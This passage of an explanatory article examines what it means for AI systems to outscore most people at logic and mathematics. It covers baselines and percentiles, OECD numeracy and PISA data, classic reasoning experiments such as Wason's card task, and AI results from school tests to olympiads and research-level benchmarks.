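# Are AI systems better than most people at logic and mathematics?

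## What does it mean to say that AI is better than most people at reasoning?

Reasoning means drawing conclusions from information. People reason when they check whether an argument holds, work out the rule behind a row of numbers or solve an equation. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have compared their programs with people since the early days of the field. Most of the systems they compare today are based on large language models, programs that are trained on enormous collections of text to predict the next word and can answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers usually make the comparison with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers.

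*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items. Even where a baseline exists, terms such as "superhuman" and "human-level" are used loosely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses "superhuman", in quotation marks, for models that exceed the average human accuracy on a benchmark. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that "human-level" verdicts depend on the benchmark and on the people in the sample, who are often those easiest to recruit. "Better than most people" is more definite than either term and can be defined exactly.

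### The claim and the five choices inside it

For a given test, the claim is that the share of the reference population scoring below the AI system exceeds one half. The reference population is the group of people whom the claim is about: all adults in a country, say, or everyone who entered a competition. If that population has N members and the AI system scores *a*, the claim is

(number of people who score less than *a*) / N > 1/2.

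The left-hand side, written as a percentage, is the system's percentile. (National Academies Press' *Glossary* calls this figure the percentile rank and uses "percentile" for the score itself, but in everyday usage "percentile" can mean either.) *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends the same calculation.

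To work out what fraction of people AI outperforms at reasoning, we first have to specify the tasks, the reference population, the conditions, the scoring rule and the AI system.

The first thing to settle is which tasks to compare, because some tests prove very little. A pocket calculator outscores nearly everyone at long multiplication, but few would conclude that it reasons better than people do. The difficulty of the test also matters. If 60% of people get full marks, no system can outscore most people, since even a perfect score beats only the other 40%. A single correct answer is enough to outscore most people on a test where 60% of them score zero.

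*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined comparison class, because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools, and that "human-level intelligence" therefore cannot define general intelligence. This objection is fair when no population is specified, but much weaker when one is. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That choice leaves out adults who did not finish school, and whether it is the right one is a separate question. Sample size also limits what anyone can conclude. If a system outscores six of ten randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for its percentile in the whole population runs from about 26 to 88, so it could be better than most people or worse than most.

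The test conditions include the time limit, the instructions and the available tools. A person with a calculator and a person without one are in effect taking different arithmetic tests. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, is less strict. It recommends that developers disclose any important differences between the AI's test and the people's.

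A scoring rule turns the answers of both the AI system and the human baseline into numbers. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, where an answer must exactly match the correct one to count. This rule gives full credit for a lucky guess and none for a sound method if an arithmetic slip makes the final answer wrong.

The rule for combining people's answers can change the human baseline a lot. Suppose three people answer three questions and each gets a different one wrong. Each person scores two out of three, but the majority answer is right every time, so a majority vote produces a perfect baseline that none of them achieved. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims that AI outperforms people at language understanding, asks researchers to state whether they averaged individual scores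 or took a vote, and to publish each person's answers so that others can recompute the baseline.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of game-like environments, the way the human baseline is calculated can put it well above the typical tester's performance. Ten members of the public try each environment. For each level, the benchmark's makers rank only the people who finished, by how few actions they needed, and take the upper-median performer as the baseline. If five of the ten finish a level, the baseline is third place, and a system that matches it has done better than seven testers, the two less efficient finishers and the five who did not finish.

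The last choice is what to count as the AI system. A bare model receives a question and produces an answer. Developers can also surround the model with software, called a harness, that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts, and the same model may score quite differently inside it. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this makes a model "more intelligent" when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also warn that one system can give very different answers to the same item on different runs. A single run is therefore a noisy measurement of the system.

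### Beating the average, beating experts, beating people at everything

Three other claims often stand in for this one, and none of them is equivalent to it.

The most common substitute for "better than most people" is "better than the average score". Suppose that five people take a test and score 10, 20, 30, 95 and 95. Their mean is 50. An AI system that scores 40 is below the mean but outscores three of the five people, because the two high scores pull the mean above what most of the group achieved. A system can also beat the mean without beating most people. If the five scores are 5, 60, 60, 60 and 65, the mean is again 50, and a system that scores 55 outscores only one person. A test that most people find manageable and a few find baffling could produce scores like these.

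The claim corresponds to the median, the middle score when the scores are listed in order. The median is 30 in the first group and 60 in the second. In any group with an odd number of members, a system outscores most of them if and only if it scores above the median. In a large population, it makes almost no difference whether the number is odd or even.

The mean and the median can be far apart in real data. For example, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an old survey in which AI experts gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Answers could range from 2012 to 5000, and some very late ones moved the mean by four decades. Test scores have a fixed maximum, which limits how far the mean can move, but a few people can still move it enough to reverse the conclusion, as the two groups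 of five show.

A published mean is therefore not enough to settle whether AI beats most people. One needs the median or, better, the individual scores.

Being better than most people at reasoning is different from being better than experts. A system might outscore 95% of adults on a mathematics test and still lose to nearly every professional mathematician, since mathematicians are a tiny fraction of adults. A system that loses to experts may therefore still be better than most people, and testing it against most people gives little evidence of how it compares with experts. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, asks benchmark makers to explain how they measured human performance and whether they tested an average group or experts.

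The claim that AI beats most people on every kind of task is much stronger. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including reasoning, and distinguish systems that score above the human median on all ten from systems that fall below it on at least one. They think the second kind is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, however high its other scores. The same distinction applies within reasoning, where a system can be far ahead of most people on equations but behind them on visual puzzles. Whether such a system is better "overall" depends on how one combines the results from different tasks.

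A system can beat most people on each of several tests even if most people beat it on at least one of them. Suppose three people take three tests, and each person beats the system on a different test and loses to it on the other two. The system then beats two of the three people on each test, but it beats nobody on all three tests.

### Deduction, induction and mathematical problem solving

"Logic and mathematics" sounds like one subject. The items under that heading ask for at least three kinds of thinking.

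Deduction means reaching a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Here is an example: *Every bus on route 9 is electric. This bus is electric. Does it follow that this bus is on route 9?* The answer is no, because other routes may have electric buses too. No further evidence about buses could change this answer. Burnell and colleagues treat this lack of ambiguity as the defining feature of deduction.

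Induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. For example, a test might ask what comes next in the sequence 2, 6, 18, 54. Most people would multiply by three and answer 162, but the numbers also fit a cubic formula that gives 130. A test-setter who marks 162 as correct expects people to choose the simplest rule, which is sensible but not logically necessary. Inductive conclusions are only probable. An induction question therefore partly measures whether the test-taker finds the same rule natural as the person who wrote it.

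Mathematical problem solving means using mathematical concepts and techniques to solve a problem without being told which method to use. *A farmer has hens and goats, with 20 heads and 56 legs in total. How many goats are there?* One way to solve this is to imagine that all 20 animals are hens, which would give 40 legs. The other 16 legs must come from goats, which each have two more legs than a hen, so there are 8 goats. The work is in representing the situation, choosing a plan and carrying it out, since the arithmetic is trivial.

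The taxonomy in Burnell and colleagues splits mathematics in two for roughly this reason. It places calculation, including basic arithmetic and algebra, under reasoning, and mathematical problem solving under a composite faculty that also draws on planning, knowledge and learning from the material at hand. So a test of "mathematics" may mostly measure calculation, remembered techniques or the search for a new idea, and a test of "logic" may consist of deductions, pattern puzzles or both. The claim that AI is better at logic and mathematics therefore combines several claims, some of which may be true while others are false.

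### What a test score can tell

A construct is the ability that a test's makers want to measure, such as deductive reasoning, and a test score is only evidence of that ability. Kearns points out that people care mainly about whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark.

A test score can be a poor guide to the ability the test is meant to measure. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary* gives the example of a science test that demands more reading and mathematics than the subject requires, so that pupils' scores differ for reasons other than their ability in science. A deduction question written in convoluted English has the same fault. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler case, the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score would not predict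 how well a language model handles larger numbers.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one system from another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error of that gap. This gives a ratio *R* and an index exp(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its error. The error estimate uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks do not look artificially precise. For a benchmark of 400 items on which the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%, the error is about 7 percentage points, *R* is about 0.42 and the index is about 0.84, which falls in the paper's "high" band.

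Their definition of saturation deliberately makes no reference to people. If models reach the human level on a benchmark but still differ clearly from one another, the benchmark is not saturated. A saturated benchmark can still show that AI beats most people, if most people score well below the top.

The comparisons above concern rank, which is only one way to interpret a score. James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, describes how an alternative developed in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each with earlier trainees, which worked well for picking the best candidates. Later he worked on teaching methods that brought nearly every student close to a perfect score, and comparing students became useless because their scores barely differed. In 1963 he proposed measuring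 scores against a defined body of skill or knowledge instead. Specialists call comparing a score with other people's norm-referenced interpretation, and comparing it with a defined skill criterion-referenced interpretation.

Popham's example is a spelling test that samples 250 difficult words. A pupil who gets 90% right has mastered about 90% of the words, however well the other pupils do. But the same score may put the pupil at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the others spell.

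"Better than most people" describes how an AI system compares with people, not which problems it can solve. If most entrants solve none of the six problems on a hard exam, a system that solves one has done better than most of them, even though it failed the other five.

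## How well do most people do on logic and mathematics?

The best evidence on adults' mathematics comes from the Survey of Adult Skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs it about once a decade. In the latest round, in 2022 and 2023, interviewers tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The evidence on logic is more limited and comes mostly from psychology experiments with university students.

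### Adults' numeracy

The survey tests numeracy, which means using and reasoning with mathematical information in everyday life, such as prices, timetables and charts. Scores run from 0 to 500. The average across the OECD countries that took part was 263, with a standard deviation of 58, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, which also divides the scale into levels:

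| Level | Score | Share of adults | What people at this level can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | under 176 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers, shown in pictures or very simple layouts |
| 1 | 176 to 225 | 16.3% | Take one or two steps with whole numbers, decimals, and common fractions and percentages, when the information is explicit |
| 2 | 226 to 275 | 30.6% | Carry out multi-step calculations, read slightly complex charts and check simple claims |
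| 3 | 276 to 325 | 30.6% | Combine several sources of data and satisfy several conditions at once |
| 4 | 326 to 375 | 12.2% | Plan multi-step solutions in unfamiliar settings, with information that may not be explicit |
| 5 | 376 and over | 1.7% | Work with complex, formal mathematics and judge whether a set of data supports a claim |

So 25% of adults are at Level 1 or below and 14% are at Level 4 or 5. The median adult is in the upper part of Level 2. If scores are spread evenly within that level, the median is about 267, and this is roughly the score an AI system would have to exceed to be better than most adults at numeracy. (The OECD average gives every country equal weight, so the median of all the adults pooled together would be somewhat different.)

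The OECD places questions on the same scale as people. A question's difficulty is the score at which a person has a 67% chance of answering it correctly. In *Improving the Quality of Numeracy Skills*, Tout describes three of the questions. The easiest, with a difficulty of 198, shows an advertisement for a three-day bike tour that lists each day's distance, and asks for the total. By the same even-spread approximation, about 84% of adults have at least a 67% chance of getting it right.

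A harder question, at 260, shows two pie charts of the world's population in different years, each divided into rural areas, smaller urban areas and larger urban areas. It asks what percentage of people lived in urban areas in one of those years. It takes only one addition, but people must notice that "urban" covers two slices and ignore the chart for the wrong year. About 54% of adults have at least a 67% chance of answering it correctly.

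The figure falls to about a quarter for a question at 307. A table lists the prices of a single concert and a six-concert season ticket in several seating categories. For students it lists only the single price, and the question asks what a student season ticket would cost under the same formula. Test-takers have to work out for themselves that the formula is a percentage discount. Suppose an ordinary seat costs £50 and the season ticket £240. Six single tickets would cost £300, so the discount is 20%. If a student seat costs £20, six would cost £120, and the same discount brings the season ticket to £96.

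Tout concludes that difficulty depends largely on finding and interpreting the mathematics in a situation, and less on the mathematical content itself. Numeracy scores therefore partly measure reading. Language also affects them. About 1.7% of respondents could not take the assessment because of a language barrier, so the OECD estimated their scores from their background characteristics. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of this group had at least a post-secondary qualification, so some of them may be good at mathematics in another language. But the whole group adds only 1.6 percentage points to the 31% of adults who are low in literacy or numeracy, too little to move the median far.

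The survey is much less informative about the very best adults. The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists only two numeracy questions at Level 5. This hardly matters when comparing AI systems with most people, though it would be a serious problem when comparing them with mathematicians.

Average scores differ a lot between countries, with 294 in Finland, 291 in Japan, 249 in the United States and 214 in Chile. In Japan, 10% of adults score at Level 1 or below, compared with 56% in Chile. A system that scored 250 would probably score higher than most adults in Chile and lower than most adults in Finland. The differences within countries are even larger. On average, the adult at a country's 90th percentile scores 144 points higher than the adult at its 10th, whereas the Finnish average is 80 points higher than the Chilean one.

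### Fifteen-year-olds' mathematics

Students aged 15 take a different OECD test, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). In 2025, more than 760,000 students took it, representing about 33 million in 91 countries and economies. PISA has its own scale, so its scores are not directly comparable with the adult scores.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports an average mathematics score of 463 in OECD countries, 9 points lower than in 2022. The OECD puts the fall since 2015 at 22 points, or just over a year of learning. An AI system with a fixed level of ability would therefore rank somewhat higher among the 15-year-olds of 2025 than among those of 2015.

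PISA treats Level 2 of its six levels as the minimum people need to take part fully in society. Students at Level 2 can recognise how to represent a simple situation mathematically, such as comparing the lengths of two routes or converting a price into another currency. At Levels 5 and 6 they can model complex situations and choose between strategies for solving them. According to the OECD's *Fifteen-year-old students in Costa Rica and the context in which they learn*, 65% of students in OECD countries reach Level 2 and 8% reach Level 5 or 6.

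In Costa Rica only 30% of students reach Level 2, so a system that just reached Level 2 would outscore about 70% of students there. In the Chinese regions of Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which take part as one group, 54% of students reach Level 5 or 6, so a system at the top of Level 4 would score below most students there. These figures cover only students. Those who took the test in Costa Rica represent about 73% of the country's 15-year-olds, and the rest would probably have scored lower.

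### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the English psychologist Peter Wason introduced a logic puzzle that became one of the most studied tasks in psychology. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is: *if a card has a vowel on one side, then it has an even number on the other side.* Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

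Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can break the rule. Solving the puzzle means asking whether each card could have that combination.

- The A is a vowel. An odd number on the back would break the rule, so this card must be turned over.
- The K is not a vowel. The rule says nothing about consonants, so the number on the back does not matter.
- The 4 is even. If there is a vowel on the back, the card fits the rule. If there is a consonant, the rule does not apply to it. Neither result can break the rule.
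- The 7 is odd. A vowel on the back would break the rule, so this card must be turned over too.

The answer is A and 7. Most people choose the A and the 4, or the A alone. Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Insight into a Reasoning Task*, pooled results from experiments with 128 participants, of whom 59 chose the A and the 4, 42 chose only the A, and 5 (4%) gave the right answer. In later experiments with abstract versions of the task, more people have often answered correctly, but they were still a minority.

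Far more people solve the task when the rule is about a drinking age. Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, asked students in Florida to imagine that they were police officers enforcing the rule *if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19*. The four cards, one per drinker, showed "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age". The logic is the same as before, and the right cards are the beer and the 16-year-old. Of the 40 students, 29 chose them, but none of the 40 solved an abstract version.

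Familiar subject matter does not explain all of this improvement. Griggs and Cox also tested rules about travelling to particular towns by particular kinds of transport. Earlier researchers had found such rules easier than letters and numbers, but Griggs and Cox's students did little better with them. The drinking rule seems to help because it gives permission under a condition. Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, tested a permission rule with almost no content: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61% of their participants solved it, compared with 19% for the version with letters and numbers.

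### Believable conclusions and tempting answers

A syllogism is a deductive argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises. People often judge the conclusion by whether they believe it, a tendency known as belief bias. Here is an argument of the kind that Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*:

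*No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.*

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, which leave open the possibility that cigarettes are the only addictive things. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe.

The experimenters told participants to assume that the premises were true and to accept only conclusions that necessarily followed from them. Over three experiments, participants accepted these shares of the arguments:

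| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People are right about 90% of the time when logic and belief agree, but about 43% of the time when the two conflict, which is worse than tossing a coin. A test-maker can therefore change the human baseline substantially by choosing how many arguments have conclusions that conflict with common knowledge.

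*Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs* (Dube, Rotello and Heit, 2010) argued that belief makes people more willing to say "valid" but does not change how well they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The table might suggest that people reason more carefully about conclusions they disbelieve, because validity makes a difference of 46 points there and only 18 points for believable ones. The paper argued that this apparent difference in reasoning came from the way researchers had analysed the answers. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and broadly agreed, though it found that the pattern varied from person to person. If this account is right, people have more logical ability than their answers to the conflicting arguments suggest.

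Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test creates a similar conflict using three short arithmetic questions, each of which has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. The best known is: *A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?* The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

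In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), Frederick reported the scores of 3,428 people, most of them American university students, on a three-question test. Of these people, 33% got no question right, 28% got one, 23% got two and 17% got all three. A system would have to answer two correctly to outscore most of them (61%). Scores varied widely between universities, with 48% of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology getting all three right, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo, where 64% got none.

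The mathematics is easy, and Frederick's respondents did much better on a similar question with no tempting wrong answer, about a banana and a bagel that together cost 37 cents. People who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question thought it was easier than those who solved it did. On average, they estimated that 92% of others would get it right, while those who solved it estimated 62%.

### Poor reasoning, a reasonable reading or too little effort?

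Psychologists disagree about why people make these errors. Some think the errors reflect real limits on reasoning. Others think participants are sensibly answering a slightly different question from the one the experimenter intended, or are not trying very hard.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994), Oaksford and Chater gave the best-known defence of the participants. They argued that people treat the four cards like evidence in ordinary life, where they test a rule by looking for the most informative cases. Suppose you want to test whether everyone who ate at a certain market stall fell ill. In a town of 1,000 people, 20 ate there and 50 are ill. If the claim is true, all 20 customers are among the ill, so 40% of ill people ate at the stall. If the stall has nothing to do with the illness, only about 2% of them did. You can quickly learn which explanation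 is more likely by asking a few ill people where they ate. Asking healthy people is nearly useless, because none of them ate there if the claim is true and only about 2% did if the stall is harmless.

Ill people correspond to the 4 card and healthy people to the 7. So the choice Wason counted as an error is a good one when the things the rule mentions are rare, as they usually are. Oaksford and Chater pooled results from 34 abstract versions of the task and found that 89% of participants chose the A, 62% the 4, 25% the 7 and 16% the K, the order their theory predicts.

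This explanation is attractive but has problems. Wason's puzzle has only four cards, and the participant can turn over any of them, so there is no large population to sample from. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2018) reviewed 228 experiments in *On Selecting Evidence to Test Hypotheses* and found that people's choice of one card depended on which others they chose, which is hard to explain if people assess each card separately by how informative it is. If A and 4 were the more intelligent answer, we would also expect the most able participants to prefer it. But Stanovich and West (1998) found in *Cognitive Ability and Variation in Selection Task Performance* that students who chose A and 7 had higher scores on American university admissions tests.

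A simpler version of the defence is that people misread the rule, but very few people turn over the cards that this misreading would require. In conversation "if" often means "if and only if", as in "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you £10". Someone who read Wason's rule this way would have to turn over all four cards, because a K with an even number on the back would also break it.

There is better evidence that wording matters in probability problems. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a scan detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The same problem can be stated in counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have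 cancer, or about 8%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students 15 such problems and found that switching from percentages to counts raised the share of correctly reasoned answers from 16% to 46%. People can therefore score low on one wording of a problem and much higher on another, though this does not prove that the original errors were misunderstandings, because the counts do some of the calculation for the reader.

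Success on the drinking-age puzzle is also weaker evidence that people can solve the abstract version than it first seems. In the abstract version, people have to work out whether a rule is true, while the police officer in the drinking-age puzzle takes the rule for granted and looks for people breaking it. These are different tasks, even though the same two cards are correct in both.

Effort affects scores on long school tests that do not count toward students' grades. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues offered students money for correct answers to mathematics questions just before the test, too late for them to study. American students' scores rose substantially, while those of students in Shanghai did not. Differences in motivation may therefore explain some of the gap between countries on tests such as PISA, though perhaps not a large part in every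 case. Chalkbeat (2026), an American education news site, reports that students in the United States were less likely than those elsewhere to rush their answers in PISA 2025, a sign that most of them took it seriously.

Paying people makes little difference to how well they do on short puzzles. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, using tasks that included questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test and a version of Wason's puzzle. The largest rewards were worth more than a month's income. Students who could win them took about 40% longer to answer, so they were evidently trying harder, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2019), which combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries, found that payment had no detectable effect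 on scores.

*The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies, with 72,310 participants, that focused on the bat-and-ball problem. The studies tried many ways to get people to reconsider their answers. Many participants kept their first answer even when they saw simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Laziness does not easily explain this, and the question is not ambiguous.

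Different explanations may well be right for different tasks. Misreading plausibly explains some of the errors on Wason's card task, though probably not all of them. Neither misreading nor low effort explains much of the bat-and-ball error. The simplest conclusion there is that many people reason badly when a wrong answer looks obviously right.

### The standard that "most people" set

The dispute affects what a high AI score means more than whether AI outscores people. If people fail Wason's puzzle because they are answering a different question, a system that solves it has shown that it reads the puzzle as a logician would, but not necessarily that it reasons better than they do. It still outscores them under the scoring rule.

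Most people are easy to outscore on these tests. One correct answer to the abstract puzzle beats 123 of the 128 participants in Johnson-Laird and Wason's data. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, two correct answers out of three beat most of Frederick's respondents. Those participants were mainly students, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that students do better than other people on the test, so the score needed to beat most adults is probably lower.

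Most people are much harder to beat on familiar problems. To beat the median adult at numeracy, a system must read charts, ignore irrelevant figures and do calculations with several steps. Griggs and Cox gave 40 students the drinking-age puzzle and 29 solved it, so a system could at best match most of them.

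## How do AI systems score on mathematics tests compared with people?

In 2021 the best AI systems were about as good at mathematics as primary-school children. By October 2026 they could solve most of the research problems that professional mathematicians set them. As the tests got harder, the people they were compared with changed from schoolchildren to teenagers picked for national teams, and then to mathematicians working on their own questions.

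### School mathematics and adult numeracy

In 2021 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained a model on thousands of basic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and compared it with children aged 9 to 12. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that the children scored 60% and the model 55%. By 2023 OpenAI's best model could solve these problems easily. It also scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, though many teenagers could still beat that score.

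Around the same time, the OECD gave OpenAI's models mathematics questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. GPT-3.5 answered 35% correctly in November 2022, and GPT-4 answered 40% correctly in March 2023. Students averaged 51%. GPT-4 probably did worse than most students, since it was 11 points below that average, although the average is a mean and the median could differ. Both models beat the average student in reading and science, so mathematics was a weak subject for AI at the time.

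In 2021, the OECD asked experts which questions in its Survey of Adult Skills a computer could solve. Based on their answers, the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that AI could outperform between 57% and 88% of adults in numeracy, and 90% in literacy. If adults' scores were distributed then as they were in 2023, the numeracy range corresponds to scores from about 278, only slightly above the median, to about 334, which is in Level 4.

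The experts also predicted that AI would solve the whole numeracy test by 2026. Progress on harder mathematics makes this plausible, but confirming it would require testing current models on the survey's own questions, because numeracy questions often require people to identify the mathematics involved, which competition problems state outright.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

AI systems improved quickly on competitions for secondary-school students. Mint reports that OpenAI's best model scored 23% on the hardest problems of one competition exam in mid-2023, and that a later model scored 95% on the exam by the end of 2024. OpenAI's models have since scored full marks on the AIME, an American competition that bans calculators. When OpenAI's chief research officer took the AIME in his last year at school, he was one of nine students out of 8,586 to get a perfect score. A perfect score that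 year beat 99.9% of the entrants, who were already much better at mathematics than most people their age.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder still. Countries send contestants under 20, who try to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google systems together earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages that the systems could use. The systems also needed two to three days.

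A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Five human contestants earned the full 42 points.

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held in Shanghai in July, had 666 contestants, seven of whom earned perfect scores. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), then announced that their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0, had also earned full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports Xiaohongshu's claims that it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and that the rules forbade any human intervention during the test. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had a time limit.

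Both perfect scores are therefore company claims. Xiaohongshu's is stronger because the company says the organisers graded its work, while Huawei's rests on its own announcement of a 100% result. A LinkedIn post by Deedy Das, an American investor, is weaker evidence. He wrote that he had given the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42.

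If the claims are right, these systems outscored 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9%, and tied with the other seven at the maximum score. People also dispute whether the AI systems and the contestants worked under comparable conditions. But the contestants are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so a system could score much lower and still beat nearly everyone outside the contest at olympiad problems.

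### Harder problems with short answers

Once AI systems had mastered competition problems, mathematicians began writing new problems to test these systems. The best known collection is FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), FrontierMath has a set of unpublished problems in four tiers, written and reviewed by expert mathematicians, and a separate set of unsolved research problems.

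In September 2026 Epoch declared the fourth tier of FrontierMath saturated, after OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Jiang and colleagues point out that Epoch has corrected and removed a substantial number of FrontierMath problems since launching the benchmark, so scores on different versions are not strictly comparable.

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models and people on newly written problems. The main set has 340 problems at graduate level or close to research, and an easier companion set runs from school olympiads to early graduate work. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 11 models on the main set, with 30%. This score partly reflects how the researchers chose the problems. They added a problem from their own submission system to the main set only if several large models had failed to solve it. Some of those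 models were among the 11 tested, so low scores for them were to be expected.

Son and colleagues recruited 25 people, in five teams of five, for the human comparison. Three teams consisted of students with olympiad experience, one of mathematics students with other competition experience, and one of researchers with doctorates in mathematics or computer science. The teams had about four and a half hours for 79 problems, 30 from the main set and 49 easier ones. They could use computers and the internet but not AI.

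The five teams together solved 40 of the 79 problems (51%), counting every problem that at least one team solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 48 (61%) with one attempt at each. Several other models also beat the best individual team.

This is good evidence that models are better than strong mathematicians at solving many varied problems quickly, but weaker evidence about problems that people have time to think about. Each team of five had four and a half hours, which comes to 17 minutes of one person's time per problem. The researchers with doctorates did worse than the best student teams, which Son and colleagues attribute to a format that rewards competition training over specialised knowledge. People also tended to skip long problems full of notation, even when those problems were not especially hard.

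### Problems with no right answer

The same benchmark also has 99 flawed problems, which test whether a model notices that a question cannot be answered as written. Some contradict themselves, some leave out a necessary assumption and some have more than one answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. A much simpler example is the question *A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 centimetres. What is its area?* A square with sides of 5 centimetres has an area of 25 square centimetres, but a 9 by 1 rectangle has an area of 9. The right response is to say that the question does not give enough information.

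GLM-5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score, 49.5%. GPT-5 scored 43%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27% and one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored less than 3%. These scores are averages over three attempts at each problem. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in three attempts on 74% of the problems, so it could often detect flaws, but not reliably. Giving models more computing time raised their scores on the sound problems but did not consistently help with the flawed ones.

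The study does not show that a mathematician would do better, because none of the 79 problems that the human teams tried came from the flawed set. The flawed problems were submissions to the benchmark that reviewers rejected when they found the faults, so presumably many of the people who wrote them had not noticed anything wrong. All 11 models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best systems could do in late 2026.

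### First Proof

Most problems in these benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. Research mathematicians, however, have to write proofs, which other mathematicians have to read and check. In 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof to test AI systems on this kind of work. Each round consists of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians have solved them but have not published the solutions, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data.

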